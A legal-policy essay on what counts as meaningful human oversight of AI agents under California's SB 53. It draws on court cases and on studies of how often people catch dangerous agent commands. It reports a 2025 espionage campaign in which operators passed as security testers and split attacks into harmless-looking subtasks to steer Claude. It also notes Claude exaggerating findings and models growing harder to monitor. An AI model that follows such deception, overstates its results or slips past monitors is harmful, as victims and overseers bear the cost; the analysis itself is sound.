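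The appeal in *Bock* reduces the decision's weight. The law firm Ballard Spahr reported that the Third Circuit vacated the decision and told the trial court to consider first whether Bock had standing, meaning a concrete enough injury to sue. The trial court then found that he did and upheld the judgment in his favor, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing* (2017). The four-second ruling is good evidence of how one careful judge reasoned, but no appeals court has endorsed it.

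In a later case, *Felberbaum v. Mandarich Law Group, LLP* (2023), the Second Circuit ruled for the law firm even though it accepted, for the sake of argument, the debtor's points that software or non-lawyers had performed several steps of the review and that the lawyer, Matthew Salyer, could have spent less than a minute on her account. Salyer had sworn that he followed the firm's written procedure. He listed the documents he had reviewed and said he had concluded from them that his client owned the account, the balance was due, and no bankruptcy or fraud stood in the way. The court repeated that it had never set a minimum review time. The decision is a summary order, so it is not binding precedent even within the Second Circuit.

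The results probably differed because Salyer could say what he had read and what he had concluded from it. He had perhaps fifty seconds more than Gulko, which hardly explains the difference. But a company can write a procedure with "meaningful" in its title and ask employees to swear that they followed it, and a court that relied too heavily on such documents would be assessing the paperwork rather than how the employees had reviewed anything.

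The Second Circuit noted that a debt-collection firm can skip attorney review if its letter makes clear, even to the least sophisticated consumer, that nobody is acting as an attorney. The firm breaks the law by giving a false impression of review. The attorney cases are therefore closest to the state AI laws' ban on misleading statements, for example where a developer has told the public that humans approve its agents' actions, but those humans work as Gulko did.

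### The click that started a phone call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. The Federal Communications Commission, which administers the law, had long considered whether equipment could dial without human intervention, as had many courts, so businesses began to buy equipment that required human intervention.

The timeshare company Hilton Grand Vacations (2021) told the Supreme Court that it had chosen a more expensive and less efficient system, in which no call went out until an employee pressed a "Make Call" button. According to the law firm Severson, an expert witness testified in the trial court that the system required human intervention "for each and every call".

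Hilton won in the Eleventh Circuit. Justia's *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Co., LLC* (2020) gives two grounds, that the system did not use randomly or sequentially generated numbers and that it required human intervention. On the second ground, the judges compared pressing the button to tapping a stored contact on a smartphone. In the passage quoted in Manatt's *Circuit Split Continues*, they accepted that Hilton's system did the dialing, but reasoned that a smartphone does too, and nobody would say that the phone had made the call automatically. The employee had to start the call, and the reasoning did not depend on whether the employee had thought about who was being called, or why.

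A year later, the Supreme Court made the question of human intervention much less important. *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) concerned unwanted text messages Facebook sent to a man's cellphone. The justices ruled unanimously for Facebook, holding that an autodialer must be able to store or produce numbers using a random or sequential number generator (Shanor, *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*). They declined to decide how much automation is too much, reasoning that every device needs some human intervention, if only from the person who programs it. In *Months after TCPA ruling, footnote leaves long, troublesome tail*, Troutman (2021) wrote that another passage in the opinion undermined the "human intervention" standard, which he called the former bedrock of this area of law.

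*Glasser*'s other ground, about how the system generated numbers, fits well with *Duguid*. *Glasser*'s reasoning about the click is now useful mainly as an example of how a court might apply a very low standard.

A court interpreting SB 53 cannot avoid the issue of human involvement as the Supreme Court did in *Duguid*, because the oversight clause is entirely about human involvement. The federal definition of an autodialer does not mention it, so the justices could base their decision on the definition's requirement of a number generator. The Court's remark that every device needs some human intervention does help the state on one point, since it supports the view that merely starting or configuring an agent is not meaningful oversight.

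### Doctors who denied claims and managers who dismissed drivers

The California health insurance case *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* bears on the word "oversight." The plaintiffs allege that Cigna used a system called PxDx to pick out claims that did not match preset criteria, and that its doctors then rejected them in batches without opening the patients' files. They say the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total.

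The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that a medical director did decide, because its doctors used the PxDx algorithm. The Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this defense. Judge Dale Drozd held that Cigna could not read the plans to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He ruled this way even though he assumed that he owed Cigna's reading the most deference the law allows.

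The plaintiffs also relied on a California statute under which only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd again found that, on the facts alleged, the algorithm had made the denials. He added that the doctors "allegedly cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm" at 1.2 seconds per request. This remark, by a federal judge applying California law, is one of the few from a court on how quickly a person can oversee software. He seems to have treated oversight as something less than making the decision, and to have thought that the doctors might not have provided even oversight.

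The remark carries limited weight because, at this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Cigna (2025) denies in its answer that PxDx is an "algorithm". Its evidence also persuaded Drozd that PxDx had not handled the claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, so those three could not sue over its use. The case continued with other plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026. They proposed an October 29 deadline for the brief asking the court to let the plaintiffs represent a class of patients, and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

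A Dutch court went further, after hearing evidence. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases. Applying the European rule on decisions "based solely on automated processing", the court treated dismissals as automated because Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber lost partly because it had to explain what its reviewers did, whereas in a penalty action under the state AI laws the burden would ordinarily be on the state.

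### Why one click was enough and others were not

| Case | What the person did | Did it count? | What the court had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clomon* | Approved a form letter and a procedure, once | No | Whether the letter was really from a lawyer |
| *Bock* | Compared two screens for four seconds | No | Whether a lawyer had meaningfully reviewed the lawsuit |
| *Felberbaum* | Reviewed listed documents, perhaps in under a minute | Yes | Whether a lawyer had meaningfully reviewed the account |
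| *Glasser* | Clicked to start each call | Yes | Whether the equipment dialed automatically |
| *Kisting-Leung* | Allegedly denied claims in batches, at 1.2 seconds each | No, if the allegations are true | Whether a doctor had made the decision |
| Uber drivers | Reviewed dismissals, according to Uber | No | Whether the decision was solely automated |

The simplest difference is that the court in *Glasser* required only some human intervention, which a click satisfies, while the attorney cases required meaningful intervention. The oversight clause also uses the word "meaningful," so *Glasser* is a poor guide to interpreting it.

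The cases also differ in how much judgment each person's job required. A lawyer or doctor signs because someone is relying on their professional judgment. Hilton's employee pressed a button to make the phone ring, and nobody expected the employee to exercise judgment. An engineer who approves an agent's commands is somewhere in between. No professional rule requires the engineer to investigate each command, but the agent pauses for approval because some commands are dangerous and a person might notice, so the step has little use unless someone thinks about the request.

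Developers can fairly object that the attorney cases depend on what a debtor would believe on seeing a lawyer's name, while the public learns nothing from an engineer's click. That is a reason not to apply the whole professional standard. But judges had to decide what real review was before they could call the impression of review false, and that part of their reasoning doesn't depend on who received the letter. In *Kisting-Leung*, the issue was simply who had made the decision, and Judge Drozd was likewise not persuaded that pressing the button was enough.

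In all of these cases, the business benefits if the court finds that a human was involved. The law firm keeps the force of its letterhead, Hilton escapes the autodialer rules, Cigna keeps its promise to patients, and Uber avoids the limits on automated decisions. A frontier developer would also benefit, because it would stay outside the autonomous-conduct branch. An approval step can still be legitimate when the business benefits from it. Hilton openly bought its equipment to avoid the autodialer rules, and the Eleventh Circuit did not object.

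A strict reading of the state AI laws would have different consequences, though. According to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Answers the Call*, one concern in *Duguid* was that a broad definition could make ordinary phone owners liable for speed dialing or sending automatic replies. The state AI laws put their duties on a handful of large companies, so a court has no similar reason to lower the standard.

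The person who approved a command may not share the developer's interests. Suppose a bank's engineer approved the command that began a billion-dollar theft. The developer would like the engineer to testify that they had read and understood it. The engineer, who may face dismissal or a criminal investigation, would much rather say that the command was incomprehensible. A court should expect this conflict and give more weight to the logs than to either account.

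The attorney cases' rule about who must do the review should not carry over to the oversight clause. Judge Mauskopf held that no one else's review, even another lawyer's, could replace review by the lawyer who signed. The clause refers to "human" oversight and does not require a particular person or profession. In *Bock*, trained employees had checked the file before it reached Gulko, but their work did not count because they were not attorneys. Under the oversight clause, a court would have to consider what those employees saw and whether they could have stopped the suit.

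### Five questions about an approval

A court could put the useful parts of these decisions into five questions, and ask them about the approval closest to the harmful act:

1. What did the person approve: the act itself, or only a procedure, a batch or a setting that led to it?
2. What did the person look at, and did it show what the agent was about to do?
3. Was there enough time to take it in?
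4. Did the person form any view about whether the act should go ahead?
5. Would a refusal have stopped it?

The court in *Glasser* needed to answer only the last of these questions. It was enough that Hilton's employee had complete control over whether the phone rang. If the answer is "no", the approval should not count as meaningful, and it would not under most of the statutory tests. The other four questions still matter if the answer is "yes".

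Review time is best treated as evidence about the second and fourth questions. Four seconds is enough to review a command that deletes one named temporary file, but far too little for a 300-line script. A high number of approvals in a day proves little alone, but it makes a claim of careful reading harder to believe.

The fourth question should not test for good judgment or good motives. The attorney cases go further because they require a lawyer's professional opinion, which the oversight clause does not require.

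### Each action, one plan, or a setting

Suppose a freight company asks an AI agent to move its records to a new storage provider. The agent finds an old password that opens the provider's control system. It logs in and wipes the data of thousands of other customers to make room, and those customers lose more than $1 billion. One employee of the freight company dealt with the agent.

In the first version, the agent had to ask before every action, and the employee clicked "allow" 200 times. The important requests are the one to log in with the old password and the one to delete the data. If she read, understood and allowed either request, a human meaningfully oversaw a decisive step, and the developer has a strong argument that the event is outside the autonomous-conduct branch. It makes no difference that she ignored the other 198. If she spent only a second on each of these two, as she did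 on the rest, her review was weaker than Gulko's, because he at least compared his two screens.

The difficult case is a request that she read, but that named only a script, "migrate_step_7", which she could have opened but didn't. The state should win, because she couldn't know from the file name what the script did. The developer would say that she had access to everything and chose to trust the agent. But the lawyers in *Miller* and *Bock* could presumably have obtained the card agreements too. They never asked for them, and the fact that they could have didn't help them. The answer might change if she had read the same script the day before, since McNulty was willing to count knowledge that a reviewer had already gained elsewhere.

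In the second version, the agent wrote a twelve-step plan and the employee approved it once. She spent half an hour on it, asked two questions and changed the order of the steps. This was a much better review than Gulko's. But the relevant steps read only "obtain access" and "make space available", so she approved a procedure without seeing the act that did the damage. Jackson was in the same position in *Clomon* when he approved a form letter and let the computer apply it a million times. Her approval should not count for the login or the deletion, even though she reviewed the plan carefully.

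A more detailed plan could lead to a different result. If it had listed the password, the control system and the data to be wiped, she would have considered the harmful act itself and could have struck it out. The developer would then have a respectable argument, but would still have to explain how approving a plan in the morning amounts to overseeing what the agent did that afternoon. Her approval would not cover any step the agent added afterward.

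In the third version, she switched on automatic approval, and the agent stopped requesting confirmation. This fails even the standard in *Glasser*, where Hilton's evidence was that a person had to act for every call. Turning on the setting is not enough, because every device needs that sort of human intervention. She may have thought hard about it and had good reasons, but she was deciding how much to supervise, and she chose to stop approving the agent's actions herself.

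Many products offer a less extreme setting, such as a list of commands that the agent may run without asking, while it stops for approval of everything else. Those stops can count as oversight of the actions the agent asked about. If the login was on the list, or if a second AI model approved it, no human approved it. Pressler's software also screened every file for problems, and McNulty did not count this as attorney review. If the employee watched the agent's activity on her screen after changing the setting, ready to stop it, she could have been supervising it by watching, but not through anything she had approved.

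## What studies show about people who approve and monitor AI

The freight company's employee, who clicked "allow" 200 times, behaved much as most users of AI agents do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the AI company's agent for programmers, approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who stopped a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The 13.6% figure is much more useful than the 97% figure to a judge or regulator applying the quality reading, who has to decide whether a person's involvement could have changed the outcome.

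### How people supervise agents in practice

The approval rate seems to have risen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering article, gave it as 93%. The agent may be making better proposals, or users may have grown tired of reading them. Users are much choosier about plans, and reject 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that they think hardest about plans, which, like the freight company's twelve-step plan, may not mention the harmful act. The rejections don't show that users are looking for danger, since people also reject a plan when they want the work done differently.

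Many users also arrange to receive fewer approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. About 62% had at some point turned off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

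In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team subscribers to "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The product returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, although the agent may also ask for permission itself. A developer forecasting risk can no longer assume that a typical user of such a product approves each action.

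Approvals are only one kind of supervision. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analyzed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

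Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who interrupt for these reasons are paying some attention, but they are mostly trying to complete the task. The figures also can't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns without an interruption.

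Among customers who built their own systems on Anthropic's models, humans had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which include searching for unknown security flaws. An AI model made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits. The lower involvement on complex tasks is a concern for the autonomous-conduct branch because an agent capable of a major cyberattack is likely to be doing complex work.

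No other large developer appears to have published comparable figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but that figure measures what the agents can do alone, not how closely people watch them.

The best independent evidence is *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey that asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. About 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, so proof that an engineer reads the code carefully doesn't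 establish that they review the agent's actions carefully.

Developers who knew of the dangers did not review actions more carefully either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, but they do not claim that knowledge causes carelessness. The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and other doubtful responses. These limits make the exact rates uncertain, but the survey is still fair evidence that approval without close review is common.

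People do more to supervise an agent than approve its actions and interrupt it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed it afterward.

### Why the catch rate matters more than the approval rate

A 97% approval rate could mean that people approve requests without reading them or that nearly all the requests are good. Suppose two engineers each receive 1,000 requests from the same agent, 20 of them harmful, and each engineer approves 970.

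| | Engineer who reads | Engineer who clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 12 of 980 | 29 of 980 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 5% |
| Harmful requests approved | 2 | 19 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the person rejects. It separates the two engineers, while the approval rate makes them look identical. To see why, let *b* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the person rejects. Then:

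approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

Someone who knows only the approval rate has one equation and three unknowns, and can't work out *c*.

The approval rate can still set a ceiling on the catch rate. An engineer who approves 97% of requests has rejected only 3%, so *c* cannot be higher than 3% divided by *b*. If 10% of the requests were harmful, the engineer caught at most 30% of them. If 2% were harmful, as in the table, the ceiling is above 100% and so sets no limit. A high approval rate therefore points to a low catch rate only when other evidence shows that many of the requests were harmful. After an attack, investigators may be able to get that evidence by counting the harmful requests in the log.

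A high catch rate can also mislead. An engineer who rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate but also a very high *f*, and the agent would get no work done. Anyone who cites a catch rate should therefore give *f* as well.

### What earlier research found

In ordinary use, nobody knows how many of an agent's requests were harmful, so researchers usually plant errors and see who notices. They used this method to study automation bias in aviation, and later in medicine, long before AI agents existed.

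*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Expertise reduced the bias toward following the AI's suggestions but did not remove it. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often doctors make such mistakes at work, since the AI was simulated and was wrong unusually often.

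The legal scholar Ben Green applied findings like these to public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them. He also warned that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable.

Later studies have found automation bias less consistently. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found it and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had no stake in it, while the other four all used experts doing tasks close to their real jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task and found automation bias in fewer than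 10% of cases in both groups. So a lawyer can't dismiss every human reviewer just by citing automation bias. The reviewer's skill and stake in the result both matter, and the most relevant evidence comes from studies of people supervising agents.

### Experiments with AI agents

Anthropic's testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Only six of the commands that testers refused got past auto mode.

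Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the natural explanation, although people might also have come to expect harmless requests after seeing many in a row.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was about to replace manual approval with auto mode. The testers also had less reason to care than people at work, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't hurt them. An engineer responsible for a bank's payment system might do much better. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them, and the command was meant to be obvious. The exact figure may not carry over to other workplaces, but it would have to be much higher than 13.6% for manual approval to be reliable protection.

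Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but noted that it still misses 11% of cases. In an earlier test, Anthropic's automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the company said the check should not replace careful human review of critical systems. Only human oversight counts under the clause, so the quantity reading can lead to an awkward result. A person who stops one dangerous command in seven may take an event outside the branch, but a program that stops nearly nine in ten never can.

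A person may have more than one chance to stop an attack. If the attack takes five commands, each as obvious as Anthropic's, and the person has an independent 13.6% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping at least one is 1 − 0.864⁵, or about 52%. The true chance is probably lower, because someone who doesn't read the first command is unlikely to read the next four.

A second experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tested how well people check an agent's finished work. Thirty-six people completed short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

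Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, especially when comparing one person's ratings across tasks. An engineer's testimony that "I was sure it was fine" is therefore very weak evidence, but "I checked this one more carefully than usual" deserves a little weight.

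Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that spending longer leads to more catches. People who fixed the defect also spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A court should therefore be careful about treating a lack of typing as evidence that nobody was paying attention.

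This was a small laboratory study of people aged 19 to 35, and the catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. It also tested how well people reviewed code, so its 39% can't be compared directly with the 13.6% for dangerous commands.

### What helps people notice

Some permission requests are hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information (a few reports fell into both groups). One example is a request to run a file called "setup.py", which is as uninformative as the freight company's "migrate_step_7". In a survey, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of code changes) were less likely to approve destructive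 commands without close review. Those developers may simply be more careful people, so the displays may not have caused the difference.

**Feedback and warnings.** In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier work turned out. Practice may explain part of the increase. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that an alarm may do little for an engineer's attention a few hours later.

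**Skill.** Beginners in the same study fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If these results hold more widely, an employer would get a better reviewer by choosing someone who understands the work, even if that person has rarely used an agent.

**Making people think first.** *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, reports that several types of explanation for an AI system's output had no effect on how well people judged when to rely on the system. Steps that forced people to think before accepting an answer worked better. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on bad suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. People in that research also tended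 to dislike the most effective steps, which may explain why few products include them.

**Extra work discourages corrections, and more time may help.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work or when they already viewed AI favorably. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, reports that the evidence on time pressure is mixed, and the effect may depend on the task. A ten-second minimum for each approval might not help if the engineer spends that time looking at another screen.

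### From averages to one engineer

These figures are most useful for forecasts. A developer that treats approval requests as a strong safeguard in its risk assessment should explain why its customers will do much better than Anthropic's testers did. It would also have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen customers turning the requests off, since Anthropic has published how many do.

The figures are less useful after an incident, because an average cannot show what one engineer did. The incident itself is also weak evidence of how carefully the engineer reviewed requests. Even the careful engineer in the table approved two harmful requests, and a fact-finder usually sees only the cases where the reviewer missed something, because there is rarely a disaster to investigate when the reviewer catches the command.

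What people usually do also differs from what they could have done. A developer could say that 143 testers refused the dangerous command, so the step gave people a real chance to prevent harm. The state could answer that this chance had nearly disappeared after 50 requests, and that an engineer on the 200th was in an even worse position. As in the debt-collection cases, much then depends on whether this engineer read the command. If the engineer did review it, the low average is no reason to disregard that review.

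The most useful evidence would be how many requests that engineer had received before the harmful one, what the screen showed, and whether the engineer had previously refused bad proposals from the same agent. If the engineer had refused five of six earlier harmful requests, that would be better evidence about the quality of the supervision than thousands of approvals of harmless ones.

### As models become more capable

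All of these numbers come from particular models, and newer models may be harder to supervise. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. According to Boone's Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state's lawsuit cites a company report with a similar finding, apparently this one. In December the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

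The OpenAI research and the British institute's finding are relevant to human oversight, although neither is a test of human reviewers. An engineer who can't read every action has to rely on what the model writes about its reasoning or on what an automatic monitor flags. If those become less reliable, the engineer may miss more problems even while being just as attentive. A developer that measured its reviewers' catch rate with last year's model should measure it again before using the figure in an assessment of this year's model.

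## Whose oversight counts when agents direct other agents

Most of the research on approvals looked at one person working with one agent. When agents assign work to other agents, a court must decide which people's oversight counts, what part of the agents' work they had to oversee, and whether another AI system can oversee it for them, before it can judge how attentive anyone was.

### Which people count

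The oversight clause refers only to a "human". The drafters named the "frontier developer or user" in the loss-of-control branch, so they could have named particular people here but did not. Meaningful oversight by one person is therefore enough, whether that person is an engineer at a bank, an outside contractor or a member of the developer's staff, and even if the developer has never heard of them.

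The developer's staff are hard to classify because they watch many customers at once. Suppose a developer employs fifty analysts to look for misuse across millions of accounts. If an analyst opens a session during an attack, understands it and can close the account, a human is overseeing the attack. If no analyst opens the session, the team's existence shows only that someone could have overseen it. If having a team were enough, any developer with a safety team could argue that its models never act unsupervised. Few developers would want to avoid the branch by proving that their analyst watched a billion-dollar theft and let it continue, though they could.

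Someone with no formal role can count too. A night guard who unplugs a server halfway through a theft has intervened, provided the agent was running on that server. The clause describes how the model engaged in the conduct, so the better reading counts only people with some power over the model. It excludes the victim's security team if they can only protect themselves from it. If blocking the attacker's traffic were "human intervention", a hospital could take an attack out of the branch just by defending itself, and nearly every large cyberattack meets some resistance.

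Knowledge of what an agent is doing and the power to stop it may also belong to different people. Suppose a clerk sees an agent's transfers but can't stop them, and the administrator who could is in another city and doesn't see them. They could have overseen the agent together, but neither has overseen it unless one of them called the other.

### The attacker as overseer

The criminal who runs the agent is the hardest person to classify, as a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 shows. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing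 defenses. Their software used Claude as a coordinator that split each attack into small technical tasks for sub-agents, and each task looked legitimate by itself.

Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and then made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to an estimate in Anthropic's shorter post under the same title. They approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to reach more systems, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

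Anthropic wrote of "minimal human oversight" in one passage and used "human supervision" in a heading elsewhere. It was not interpreting SB 53, which had not yet taken effect, so neither label carries much legal weight. But they show how easily the same facts can fit both descriptions.

Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives a figure for the victims' losses, so suppose that a similar campaign cost them more than $1 billion. If the operators' decisions amounted to meaningful oversight, the autonomous-conduct branch does not cover the attack. The other branches probably don't cover it either. The weapons branch does not mention cyberattacks, and a model that does what its user wants is not evading that user's control. The state might argue that the model had evaded its developer's control, but users tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, as they did here, is different from the model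 evading control.

The state could answer that oversight means keeping conduct within limits on behalf of someone to whom the overseer is accountable, such as an employer or the public. On this reading, a thief who directs an agent is taking part in the theft, not overseeing it. Ordinary usage gives this reading some support, as does the corporate duty of oversight, which directors owe to their company. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) also help, because they include AI-enabled hacking and "malicious uses" among the California Legislature's concerns. Given those concerns, it would be strange if a developer had less to report when hackers supervised their agents closely.

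But "intervention" does not imply restraint or accountability, and the element is not met if any one of the three is present. Lawyers also call some criminals supervisors. For example, the federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a "manager or supervisor" of a large criminal scheme.

The restraint reading would also make every criminal's AI attack unsupervised, however closely the criminal directed it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered models that merely assisted in a cyberattack, but the legislature removed that coverage. The finding about malicious uses doesn't require such a broad reading either, because a criminal can use an agent maliciously without overseeing it, for example by launching it and leaving it unattended.

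On balance, a criminal's oversight should count, but only if it meets the same standard as anyone else's. An attacker who approves forty commands without reading them provides no more oversight than an engineer who does the same. The operators in the 2025 campaign probably did meaningfully oversee the break-ins. They reviewed Claude's findings before approving a break-in, and they had to check its results because Claude often exaggerated them.

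A legislature could fix this gap better than a court, because it could cover human-directed attacks without stretching the word "oversight". For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, adds "cyber weapon" to its weapons branch, which has no oversight test. The branch covers help with developing or releasing such a weapon if that help is not publicly available. The attack code that Claude wrote might qualify, although the bill does not define "cyber weapon". As a federal bill from 2026, it can't show what California's legislators meant in 2025.

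### What the person must oversee

A person can oversee an agent's goal, its plan, each of its actions, or the harmful act. In the espionage campaign, the operators set the goal and approved the main stages but saw very few of Claude's individual actions. At its busiest, Claude made several requests per second.

Whether a human set the goal is too broad a test, because giving the first instruction does not count as meaningful oversight. A human's approval of a plan does not count either if the plan leaves out the harmful act.

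Requiring human review of every action would be too strict. Nobody reads everything a busy agent does, so almost all agents would count as unsupervised, and a court would in effect be reading "no meaningful" oversight as "incomplete" oversight. That might have been a fair reading of "limited human intervention", but the legislature dropped those words.

That leaves the harmful act, which the clause's grammar also supports. In a theft, the act is taking the property. In a cyberattack, the act is harder to identify because SB 53 does not define "cyberattack", which could mean one break-in or a campaign lasting months. California's main computer crime statute, Penal Code section 502, treats unauthorized access, copying data and damaging data as separate offenses, so a court would have some reason to examine each separately.

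One incident can then include some harmful acts that a person oversaw and others that nobody oversaw. The definition covers harm "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model" that is doing one of the listed things. On a literal reading, one unsupervised attack within the incident is enough, even if a person approved all the others. A court would probably also require the unsupervised act to have contributed materially to the harm. Without that requirement, a trivial unsupervised login could bring a theft into the branch even though a person had directed every important step.

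This matters more for agent chains than for single agents. In the freight company example, all the harm depended on one login and one deletion, so an employee who understood either had overseen a decisive step. If forty agents break into forty companies, a person who understands one break-in may know nothing about the other thirty-nine.

In Anthropic's second example from the espionage campaign, Claude worked on a victim's database for two to six hours, extracting password data, creating a hidden account for later access and downloading the results. An operator then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the final data to take. If a billion-dollar loss came from the hidden account, the state could argue that nobody had overseen its creation, because the review came afterward. The developer would answer that anyone who approves a break-in to steal data has approved the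 usual steps that follow. That answer is stronger if the findings the operator read before the break-in mentioned the database, and weaker if Claude discovered it afterward.

### Two older definitions of acting without a human

Lawmakers have already had to define automated action in financial trading and contract law. Their definitions produce very different results when applied to AI agents.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has special rules for algorithmic trading, in which an algorithm determines details of an order such as its timing, price or quantity. The definition of *algorithmic trading* in the FCA Handbook, the rulebook of Britain's financial regulator, repeats the EU requirement that there be "limited or no human intervention". Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), a system meets this requirement if it makes decisions,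 within preset parameters, at any of the stages of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order.

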